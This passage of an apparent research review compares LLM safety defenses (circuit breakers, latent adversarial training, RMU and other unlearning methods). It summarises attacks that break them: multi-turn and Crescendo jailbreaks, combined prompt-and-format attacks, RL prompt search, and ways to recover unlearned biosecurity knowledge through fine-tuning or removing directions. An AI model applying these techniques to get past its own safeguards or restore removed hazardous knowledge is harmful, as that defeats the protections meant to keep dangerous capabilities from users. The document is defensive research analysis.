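The original low rates were therefore partly due to a weak search. Generating several answers gives the attack more chances to succeed and the grader more chances to make a mistake, so the rates of 51.7% and 57.2% are the fairer comparison with the original ones. The result provides little evidence about layers. An altered embedding enters below layer 0 and passes through every trained layer, so the defense could have reacted at any of them, but the success rates don't show whether it reacted and failed or never reacted.

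A few days after the defended models were released, outside researchers published an informal test that found the Llama-3 version moderately vulnerable. Their attack searched for a prompt that would make the model begin its harmful answer with a different opening than the usual one. A commenter objected that they had tuned the attack on a single request, which shows little about how much harder the defense makes an attacker's work. The researchers replied that they had found a working opening very easily. Another commenter argued that even a single failure is informative about a method meant to hold up in the worst case. A second attack, which used the model's internal activations to guide the search for a prompt, also broke the defense easily.

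*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports the broadest test, in which attacks on 12 defenses broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Against circuit breakers, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a language model proposing prompts and learning from the score each one received. This attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests, and they checked by hand that it had not just exploited errors in the grader. They gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, rather than how much computing that would take.

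Nasr and colleagues explain the result by comparing it with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. There, only training that kept searching for new perturbations gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. The comparison fits circuit breakers loosely, because they are trained on harmful text rather than on attacks. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does keep searching for new perturbations, but it was not among the 12 defenses. The attack learned from scores assigned to the model's behavior, so it did not need to know which layers the defense used.

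### Long conversations

People can break these defenses without optimization. Li, Han and colleagues (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024) gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The testers attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B, defended by circuit breakers, targeted LAT, DeRTa and Cygnet. DeRTa is refusal training that acts on the output, and Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other controls on hidden states.

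On the first three, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. On Cygnet, they succeeded 70.4% of the time. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0% in nine of their ten tests on that model and 7.9% in the tenth, the embedding attack. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against LAT. More than 90% of the successful attacks needed more than one turn.

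The human and automated results aren't strictly comparable, since the human testers could hold a conversation and vary the randomness of the model's answers. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but the human testers broke it more often. Choosing layers by their performance against automated attacks could therefore favor a version that does worse against people.

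Several of the same tactics worked against all three open defenses, even though the defenses intervene in very different places. Circuit breakers intervene at two loss layers, LAT at the embeddings and four spread-out layers, and DeRTa only at the output. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the defenses' developers may not have considered multi-turn attacks. Such a gap in training would explain the shared weakness more simply than three separate mistakes in choosing layers, although other layers might still have done better.

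Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated this kind of attack with Crescendo, which leads the model toward a harmful answer through a series of questions that each seem harmless. In 20 trials for each of ten harmful goals, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

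With about 200 trials per model, the standard error of that difference is about 5 percentage points, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The benefit also varied between topics. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for converting a firearm to automatic fire. These figures are rough because the language model's scores did not always match the researchers' judgments of what counted as a success.

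### Attacks that the defense withstands

Le and colleagues found that circuit breakers still resist fixed edits to the hidden states. In their password-locked models, one such edit recovered 99% of the hidden accuracy without circuit breakers. After circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered −11%, which means it made the model slightly worse. The other methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19%.

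This differs clearly from RMU, where removing one direction recovers much of the lost accuracy. It suggests that circuit breakers do not leave a single direction for an attacker to remove, at least in these models. Le and colleagues limit their claim to the edits they tested and note that attacks optimized separately for each input break circuit breakers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, show how a defense can withstand each of two attacks better than it withstands both together. One attack works through the prompt. The other exploits structured output, a feature that forces the model's answer to follow a format supplied by the user, and places harmful content in the format itself. They tested 50 requests on Llama-3-8B:

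| Attack | Original model | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Through the prompt | 82% | 6% |
| Through the format | 84% | 32% |
| Through both | 94% | 78% |

With 50 requests, the standard error of each rate is at most about 7 percentage points, so the jump to 78% is far too large to be due to chance. The defense did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to follow ordinary formats.

### When the defense does not trigger

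Zhang and colleagues argue that the combined attack works because the prompt keeps the harmful representation from forming, so the circuit breakers have nothing to redirect. The format, they argue, then commits the model to a harmful answer. They infer this from the success rates and did not measure hidden states.

It also can't be the full explanation. If the prompt were enough to keep the defense from triggering, it should have worked alone, but it succeeded only 6% of the time. The format probably contributes too, since a required format can rule out a refusal or an early end to the answer, so a model that would otherwise have stopped has to continue.

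Bullwinkel and colleagues examined hidden states during successful attacks. They recorded the defended model's layer 20 states on the answers in the harmful and harmless texts used to train circuit breakers, with 2,400 examples of each. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart labeled 99.9% of the test tokens correctly. Circuit-breaker training had already pushed the harmful group away from its original states, so in this model the classifier probably detects whether the defense has triggered.

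They applied the classifier to five Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand. For each one, they kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. As they included more, the classifier generally labeled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. With the whole conversation included, the states were closer to the harmless group. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose sharply.

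The same answer can therefore trigger the defense in one context and not in another. This contradicts a central assumption of circuit breakers, that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. It also supports the view that the defense fails because it doesn't trigger.

The content of the conversation matters more than its division into turns. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into a single prompt, the results were nearly identical. Hiding the model's earlier answers made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. The firearm conversation did not show the usual sharp drop as the context grew. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this topic may lie outside the harmful examples used in training.

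A deeper loss layer might not have helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original model at layer 31, the last layer, and found the same decline as the conversation got longer. Layers 21 to 31 have the same weights in both models, so if a state passes layer 20 undisturbed, they should process it much as the original model does. In these conversations, the answer's representation seems to resemble a harmless one even at the last layer. Adding conversations to the training data therefore looks more promising than moving the loss to a deeper layer.

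This evidence is limited to five conversations and one kind of attack, and in the defended model it covers only layer 20. The classifier was trained on single requests, so it may respond to some other feature of long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't compare the two models' states on the same text, which would test more directly whether the defense had changed anything.

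The informal 2024 test provides some indirect support. Circuit breakers raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the defense responds partly to how dangerous a request sounds, it will refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and miss harmful ones made through innocent questions. But it does more than match words, since a commenter found that it also refused a harmful request phrased as a euphemism and harmful requests in French.

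An attacker can also aim for this kind of failure. *Revisiting JBShield* describes attacks by Bailey and colleagues that bypass leading representation-level defenses by searching for a harmful answer and harmless-looking hidden states at the same time. Such an attack could optimize against whichever layers the designer chose.

### Computation the defense did not change

The other explanation is that the defense triggers, but information about the harmful answer still reaches the upper layers, either through token positions whose states are undisturbed or through parts of a disturbed state that the loss leaves intact. The upper layers, which are unchanged, would then use this information to produce the answer.

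Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, argue that jailbreaks succeed by using parts of the model that safety training did not erase. Their evidence comes from Eraser, a defense that trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. They did not apply this analysis to circuit breakers or LAT.

Researchers first estimated how much each parameter of the Eraser model contributes to its answers. In the middle layers, the parameters that mattered most for successful jailbreaks overlapped little with those that mattered most for plain harmful requests. They called the parameters in the plain-request group "erased" and concluded that jailbreaks work through parameters outside that group. They then traced how information moves between layers and found that the paths of jailbreaks and plain harmful requests converge toward the end of the network.

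These findings don't show that jailbreaks avoid the layers that a defense trained. Wang and colleagues describe Eraser as updating all of the model's parameters, which would leave no layer untrained. "Non-erased" only means that a parameter matters less for plain harmful requests. Some difference between the two groups is also expected, because jailbreak prompts often contain a story, code or other text that plain requests do not.

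The evidence is also correlational. The scores use gradients to estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the output. A part can score highly even if the model would give the same answer without it, because other parts can compensate. A causal test would switch off the supposedly non-erased parameters during a successful jailbreak and check whether the harmful answer disappears. It would also switch off an equal number of other parameters for comparison.

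Wang and colleagues do have causal evidence about their own defense, JPU (Jailbreak Path Unlearning). It generates new jailbreaks during training, uses similar scores to select a small share of the model's weights, and trains those weights to refuse. When they selected the same number of weights at random, the defense offered little protection. They also limited the selection to different layers of Llama-2-7B and measured how often three kinds of jailbreak succeeded:

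| Layers JPU could change | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Jailbroken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10.5% | 36.7% | 4.2% | 23.1% |
| 11 to 20 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| The last four | 3.6% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Middle to last (the standard method) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

The first two rows together cover the layers that circuit breakers train. The better overall results for later layers hint that leaving layers 21 to 31 unchanged could be a mistake. But JPU trains the model's output toward a refusal, and losses on the output also favored later layers in the FOM-UL experiments. The best version could also change more layers than the others. The ranking was different for the Jailbroken attacks, where changing layers 0 to 10 worked almost as well as the standard method.

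A direct comparison with circuit breakers is also inconclusive, because JPU's advantage may come from its training data rather than from the paths it selects. On a mixed set of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B 16.4% of the time without a defense, 14.8% with circuit breakers and 12.2% with JPU. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 21.2%, 11.2% and 4.4%. However, JPU was trained on several of the jailbreak families in the test, applied to harmful requests from the same collection of 50. The defense also became clearly weaker when Wang and colleagues stopped generating new jailbreaks during training, which suggests that the data matters.

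The evidence suggests that attacks on circuit breakers succeed because the defense fails to trigger, at least in long conversations. The Crescendo measurements come from the defended model during successful attacks, while the JPU analysis concerns another defense and does not establish a cause. The embedding and reinforcement learning attacks could still work differently. An embedding attack can use many inputs that a person couldn't type, so it may find some that produce a harmful answer even when the defense has disturbed the model's internal states.

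### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to run the original and defended models on the full text of a successful attack, including the harmful answer, and compare their hidden states at layers 10 and 20, token by token. The test would need no new method, because Zou and colleagues made this comparison for a few prompts that the defense blocked.

States that stay close to normal would mean that the defense did not trigger, while states as disturbed as on blocked prompts would mean that it triggered but the model still answered. The states could also be disturbed at some positions and normal at others. A researcher could then block attention to the normal positions to test whether the later layers rely on them.

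A second experiment could test whether triggering the defense would have been enough to stop the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that the same answer produces different states at layer 20 after a conversation than after a direct request. A researcher could insert the states from the direct request at the matching answer tokens in the successful conversation, then run layers 21 to 31.

If the model then produced nonsense, the defense would have worked if it had triggered, and the designer would need broader training data. If the model continued with the harmful answer, disturbing layer 20 would not be enough, and the designer would need a different loss or different layers. The same swap in the original model would serve as a control, because moving states between contexts could damage the answer.

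LAT requires a different measurement because it has no loss on hidden states. Its training covers perturbations up to a set size at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. A researcher could measure the distance at every layer between the hidden states at the end of a successful attack and those at the end of a plain request that the model refuses. If the distance is well above the limit at all four perturbed layers, the attack lies outside what the training covered. If it stays within the limit at those layers, the training did not produce the intended tolerance. The choice of layers would be the more likely cause if the distance stayed small at the four perturbed layers but became large at the layers between them.

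## Recovery of unlearned knowledge

A jailbreak has to get past a defense again in every conversation, but relearning makes the removed knowledge available to any prompt. The speed of relearning is also evidence about what unlearning did. Quick recovery after training on unrelated text implies that the knowledge was still in the weights, but it doesn't show which layers held it or whether unlearning at other layers would have removed it.

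### Training on unrelated text

Łucki and colleagues ran a wide range of recovery tests on RMU, using the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. For comparison, they trained two more versions. One used NPO, which makes answers from the forget set less likely. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method, to make the model prefer refusals on hazardous questions. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

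| Biosecurity accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recovery attempt | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| One optimized prefix for all questions | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

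The unrelated examples came from the general biology texts in WMDP's retain set. Ten of them restored 92% of the accuracy the RMU model had lost, and 1,000 fully restored all three models. The RMU model scored higher than the DPO model in every recovery test in the table, even though DPO is not designed to remove knowledge.

Training on general web text can also recover unlearned knowledge. When Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on such text in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, biology accuracy returned to about its original level, in most cases within 100 steps. This happened with both RMU and LLMU, which trains more layers than RMU. Training more layers was therefore not enough to make unlearning last, although the two methods also use different losses.

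Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith report a similar result in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025) and call the effect benign relearning. A small, unrelated dataset was enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge again, according to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### What each layer reveals

Łucki and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of every layer and took the highest-scoring letter out of A, B, C and D as the answer. In the original model, correct answers became readable at layer 19. In the RMU model, accuracy stayed near chance at every layer, with a maximum of 31.8%. The DPO model still gave about half the right answers at its best layer.

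RMU removes knowledge more thoroughly than DPO by this test, but less thoroughly by the recovery scores. Like the linear probes of Li and colleagues, the lens reads hidden states that still contain RMU's disturbance, so it can fail to find an answer at any of the 32 layers even when the weights that produce the answer are intact.

Łucki and colleagues found where the disturbance enters by removing directions from the unlearned model. For each layer, they took the average difference between its outputs in the unlearned and original models on hazardous questions, then projected it out while the unlearned model ran. Doing this only at the three trained layers, 5 to 7, recovered all the lost knowledge. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%, slightly more than the 54.2% they report for removing a single direction from every layer, as in the 2024 study of RMU's "junk".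 An attacker without the original model could estimate the directions by comparing hazardous text with ordinary text, which gave an accuracy of up to 54.6%.

The NPO and DPO models had no such weak point. Removing the direction at any one layer raised their accuracy to 38% at most, well below the accuracy reached by removing it at every layer. This is some evidence that an edit spread over many layers is harder to undo at a single layer. But both methods also train on the model's output, so the type of loss may explain the result instead. NPO resisted single-layer removal better than RMU but had lower MMLU accuracy, at 52.1% compared with 57.1%.

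### Recovery through prompts

Prompts written without access to the weights recover much less. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods with reworded, translated and padded versions of the biosecurity questions. RMU and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) had each lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. One kind of irrelevant padding raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%. None of the prompts changed accuracy much for RMU or for circuit breakers, which the study included as an unlearning method.

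RMU's score of about 30% hides a split. The model answered with a single letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Jang and colleagues counted everything else as a guess, worth 25%:

$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

When the model could answer at all, it did noticeably better than chance. RMU may have disturbed the model less on those questions, but the scores alone can't show this.

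Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states throughout the network. The probes recovered no meaningful information from the RMU model, with or without the padding, but in the ELM model the padding made the answers readable again. Jang and colleagues describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust. This is fair as a description of its resistance to these prompts, but probes, like the logit lens, read hidden states and not weights, so they can miss knowledge still stored in the weights.

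Prompts recover more knowledge when the attacker uses the model's weights to find them. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU by searching for a prefix that keeps the states at layers 5 to 7 close to the original model's. A prefix optimized on six questions raised accuracy on the whole test to 53.9%. The highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation, and its conversational answers were often wrong.

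In another test, they made small changes to the text of each question until no token's state at layer 7 pointed strongly along RMU's direction. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model. Similar changes at arbitrary places in the text made no significant difference. Both attacks keep RMU from triggering, as long conversations seem to do with circuit breakers. Both also target the layers RMU trained, but moving RMU to other layers would offer little protection against an attacker who can compare the two models layer by layer.

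### Training on some facts and testing on others

Recovered accuracy is good evidence of hidden knowledge only if the recovery method did not supply the answers itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this problem. By their definition, unlearning has removed the answer to a question only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

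Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning really removed the date, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger look for evidence that it is still there. They choose facts such that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the rest. If the model answers correctly on the remaining fifth, those facts must have survived in the weights.

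They used four sets of facts: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions without near-duplicates, and invented birthdays that they first taught to the model. To keep a method from passing by suppressing one format, they unlearned from ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set) and training on wrong answers, mostly with Llama-3-8B. Their measure is

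$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was above 88% in every test in which unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36% if the original model's accuracy was 70%, but a rate above 88% still suggests that unlearning removed little of the knowledge.

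Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. Even when RMU's retain weight was low enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, which is chance level, retraining recovered many of the dates. RMU's heavy retain weight may help explain why it fails at deep layers, but it doesn't explain why retraining recovers the knowledge.

In one experiment, Deeb and Roger froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and used gradient difference to unlearn some of the birthdays in the second half, which lowered accuracy on those to 32%. Retraining on other birthdays from the forget set raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 92%.

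This controlled experiment reproduces the situation that the distributed hypothesis describes. Unlearning did not change the layers that had learned the facts, and the facts came back. The experiment does not show that pretrained knowledge of virology is distributed across layers in a similar way, and Deeb and Roger are unsure how far the result applies to more natural cases. RMU also reverses the setup by changing early layers and leaving later ones unchanged. A closer test of RMU would involve teaching the facts to the second half of the layers and unlearning them in the first half.

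Their method could miss knowledge that is still in the weights. If unlearning hid each fact in a different layer, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. TULIP comes close to hiding facts this way because it picks a layer separately for each answer token. Kim and colleagues tested TULIP with paraphrases and quantization but not with relearning, and a good result in this particular relearning test would be hard to interpret.

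### Whether the tests teach the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that recovery tests can add information to a model as well as elicit what is already there. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors improved significantly, although it could not have been trained on any information about them. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after relearning on TOFU need not mean that the knowledge survived unlearning.

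The format of the retraining data also affects recovery. One model was unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another with RMU on documents, and each was then retrained on retain-set data in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the one used for unlearning. Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of how deeply a method suppressed the knowledge, because it partly reflects how much the attacker knows about the method.

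They raise a similar objection to optimized prefixes. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry roughly 1,500 bits. By their estimate, the correct answers needed to score 55% on the biosecurity test amount to about 1,430 bits, so a prefix could in principle contain them. But Łucki and colleagues optimized their prefix on only six questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to more than 1,200 others.

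To support the objection, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the whole test until it had memorized the answers, then used seven questions to optimize a prefix against it. The same prefix raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but it might have helped the model use what it already knew or choose a letter more reliably. They found that such prefixes nearly restore accuracy when the model picks a letter but help little when the score depends on the full text of the answers. Under any of these explanations, the prefix results are weak evidence that knowledge survived unlearning.

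Most of the other results hold up:

| Result | Could the test have supplied the answers? |
|---|---|
| Invented birthdays return, including after unlearning in the second half | No. A model never taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining |
| Ten general biology passages restore RMU | Very unlikely. They are few, cover other topics and are not in multiple-choice format |
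| Ten unrelated examples restore much of NPO and DPO | Not the facts, but these examples were multiple-choice questions, so practice with the format may have helped |
| General web text restores RMU and LLMU | Unlikely within 100 steps, though web text includes some biology |
| Removing directions at layers 5 to 7 restores RMU | Very unlikely. The same projection applies to every question and adds no text |

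Training on math restored most of an RMU model's biosecurity accuracy. This is also some of the stronger evidence that unlearned knowledge can be recovered, because school arithmetic could not have taught the model virology. The objection that retraining may simply teach the knowledge again weakens relearning tests on TOFU more than it weakens the main finding about RMU.

Łucki and colleagues found that five forget-set examples raised RMU's score to 62.4%. Feng and colleagues mistakenly attribute this rise to five retain-set examples. The mistake makes little difference, because ten retain-set examples raised the score to 61.6%.

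### Adding latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training (LAT) makes relearning harder. They added it to RMU and to a version of gradient ascent, which trains the model to give forget-set text a low probability. Their attack trained the model on two forget-set examples for up to 20 steps. Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model across both methods and both topics, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

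| Accuracy after relearning | Without LAT | With LAT | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biosecurity | 63.0% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Gradient ascent, cybersecurity | 42.2% | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| RMU, biosecurity | 50.3% | 43.0% | 62.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 35.0% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

All four scores are lower with LAT, but in at least two cases this is because they started lower. RMU's cybersecurity accuracy before relearning was 28.4% without LAT and 24.4% with it, and both versions then gained 6.6 percentage points. With gradient ascent on biosecurity, the LAT version gained 28.5 points and the plain one 25.6. Relearning still closed a smaller share of the gap in both cases, because LAT had widened the gap. LAT therefore seems to have made unlearning more complete without slowing its reversal.

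The differences are also uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs, and for RMU on biosecurity the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, which is larger than the difference. For RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues reported relearning scores only with the noise just before the loss layer, so their results don't show whether another placement would have resisted relearning better.

### Weak directions instead of weak layers

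Two explanations from 2026 put the weakness in the directions that unlearning changes within a layer, whatever the layer's depth. Xiao and colleagues, who had found that relearning mostly reverses changes in a few dominant directions, derived this pattern from a linear approximation of training. Each training example pushes the hidden states in a way that depends on its own state. States differ from one another mostly along the dominant directions, so the pushes do too. For a direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the approximation gives

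$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \mathbf{h}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}},\, \mathbf{v}_k\rangle^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2$$

apart from a small noise term. Relearning on similar text pushes along the same directions, so it reverses the largest changes first.

A patient attacker could simply train for longer, so Xiao and colleagues add an argument about noise. Suppose that a share $\rho_k$ of the variation along a direction is common to texts on the same topic, and that the rest is peculiar to each text. In a batch of $B$ examples the common part adds up, while the peculiar part tends to cancel. The ratio of signal to noise is then roughly

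$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}}$$

With 16 examples, the ratio is 12 if the texts share 90% of the variation and 0.4 if they share 1%. In the second case, the attacker's training data provides little information about the original values on other texts.

The derivation fits RMU less well than the other losses because it assumes that RMU's target vector is small compared with the variation in the hidden states. But Huu-Tien and colleagues found that, in Zephyr-7B, RMU with its original settings works only where the target vector is longer than the hidden states. The measured pattern was still similar for RMU, so the theory may be right for reasons the proof doesn't capture.

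The derivation applies to each layer separately and does not include depth. Depth could still matter indirectly, because the theory predicts slower recovery at any layer where the variation is spread more evenly over many directions or where texts on the same topic share less of it.

Xiao and colleagues call their remedy, the removal of dominant directions from the loss, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). The filter they combined it with is an existing method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). The table gives accuracy after relearning for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, using the test design of Deeb and Roger:

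| Questions | Original model, no unlearning | RMU | RMU with CIR | RMU with CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 64.0% | 49.8% | 47.6% | 39.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

On the two hazardous topics, the combination also kept MMLU within two points of the original model's 65.1%. For the dates, MMLU fell to 57.2%.

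The comparison with random directions supports this effect clearly on cybersecurity questions but only weakly on biosecurity questions. On biosecurity, accuracy after relearning was 26.4% with the dominant directions removed and 29.7% with random ones removed. This gap of about 3 points could be due to chance, since each test used a fifth of a small set of questions.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, work with the gradients of the weights. The update to a weight matrix in a feed-forward network is a sum over tokens,

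$$\Delta W = \sum_t \mathbf{g}_t\,\mathbf{a}_t^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the input to the matrix and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at its output. RepSelect finds the strongest directions in the total update for the forget set and weakens them before changing the model. For the inputs, the rule is

$$\text{new size along } \mathbf{v}_i = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i} \times \text{old size along } \mathbf{v}_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k)$$

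Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the top $k$ directions, where $k$ is normally 512. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest of these keeps 1% of its size, and everything outside the top $k$ stays the same. RepSelect treats the output gradients the same way.

The reasoning is that the strongest directions carry material the forget set shares with harmless text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions for biosecurity text corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", and accounted for 36% of the variation on retain text. When Sondej and colleagues simulated a relearning attack, those 50 directions accounted for 34% of the attacker's update within the directions they analyzed. The share was 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods' updates and about 6% for RepSelect's. An attacker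 who trains on similar text therefore alters much more of what the older methods changed than of what RepSelect changed.

RepSelect was tested against five older methods on five datasets and three models. Unlearning stopped once the model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a small, fixed amount. An attacker then trained the model on related harmful examples for ten passes. The score was the average probability the model gave each token in the forbidden answers, measured at the point in the attacker's training where it was highest. Compared with the original model, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did, with a median of 10. The score avoids the multiple-choice problem because it doesn't depend on choosing a letter. If the relearning data taught the model any of the answers, that would only make RepSelect look worse.

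But a large ratio doesn't always mean a large effect. On a dataset of abusive text about animals, RepSelect lowered the probability by only about 13% per token, although over a 50-token answer that compounds to leave 0.1% of the original probability. On the biosecurity facts, the older methods, RMU and NPO, barely lowered the answer probability before reaching the limit on side effects, so the attacker had little unlearning to reverse. The comparison therefore shows that RepSelect removes more knowledge for the same side effects, but it is weaker evidence that an equally strong RMU edit would be easier to undo.

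Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows about the defense and restricts its updates to the kind of weak directions that RepSelect changes. On biosecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, this attack raised the answer probability from 0.017 to 0.023, compared with 0.033 under ordinary relearning. The attack doesn't use strong directions, so one that combined weak and strong directions might do better.

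Neither study varied the layer. Xiao and colleagues kept their settings fixed when they compared directions, so a difference in layers can't explain their result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage would be the same at another depth. When Sondej and colleagues ran RepSelect without its filter, it failed to unlearn within the limit on side effects, which is good evidence that the filter helps. The comparison between RepSelect and RMU is harder to interpret because RepSelect filters the update to each feed-forward module, while RMU computes its loss at a single layer. Part of the difference in their results could come from where they act.

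The two studies are not fully independent either, since Sondej also helped develop CIR, which Xiao and colleagues combined with MCU to get their best results.

### Where relearning acts

None of these studies breaks down its main results by layer. The adapters that Łucki and colleagues used for relearning could change any module in the model, and their scores don't show which modules mattered. Xiao and colleagues averaged their recovery ratio over layers, although reporting it for each layer would need no new training. The closest to a layer-by-layer result comes from the informal LUNAR experiment, in which reinforcement learning mostly changed the layers below the edited one.

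Swapping layers between models would show more directly which layers restore the unlearned knowledge than measuring the size of the weight changes alone, because a small change in the right layer can undo a large edit. For example, a researcher could fine-tune an RMU model on unrelated text, then copy only layers 5 to 7 from the fine-tuned model into the unlearned one.

If copying the layers RMU edited restored biosecurity accuracy, relearning would have worked by undoing the edit in those layers, without needing changes elsewhere. If accuracy returned only after copying layers 8 to 31, the later layers would have learned to compensate for the edit. Copying layers 0 to 4 would test whether relearning had changed the input to RMU's layers so that the edit no longer triggered. Running the same swaps on models with the loss at layer 7, 15 or 25 would show whether the layers that restore accuracy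 depend on where the designer placed the loss. Models with the loss at deeper layers would need a longer target vector or a lower retain weight, so that unlearning was equally effective in all the models before relearning.
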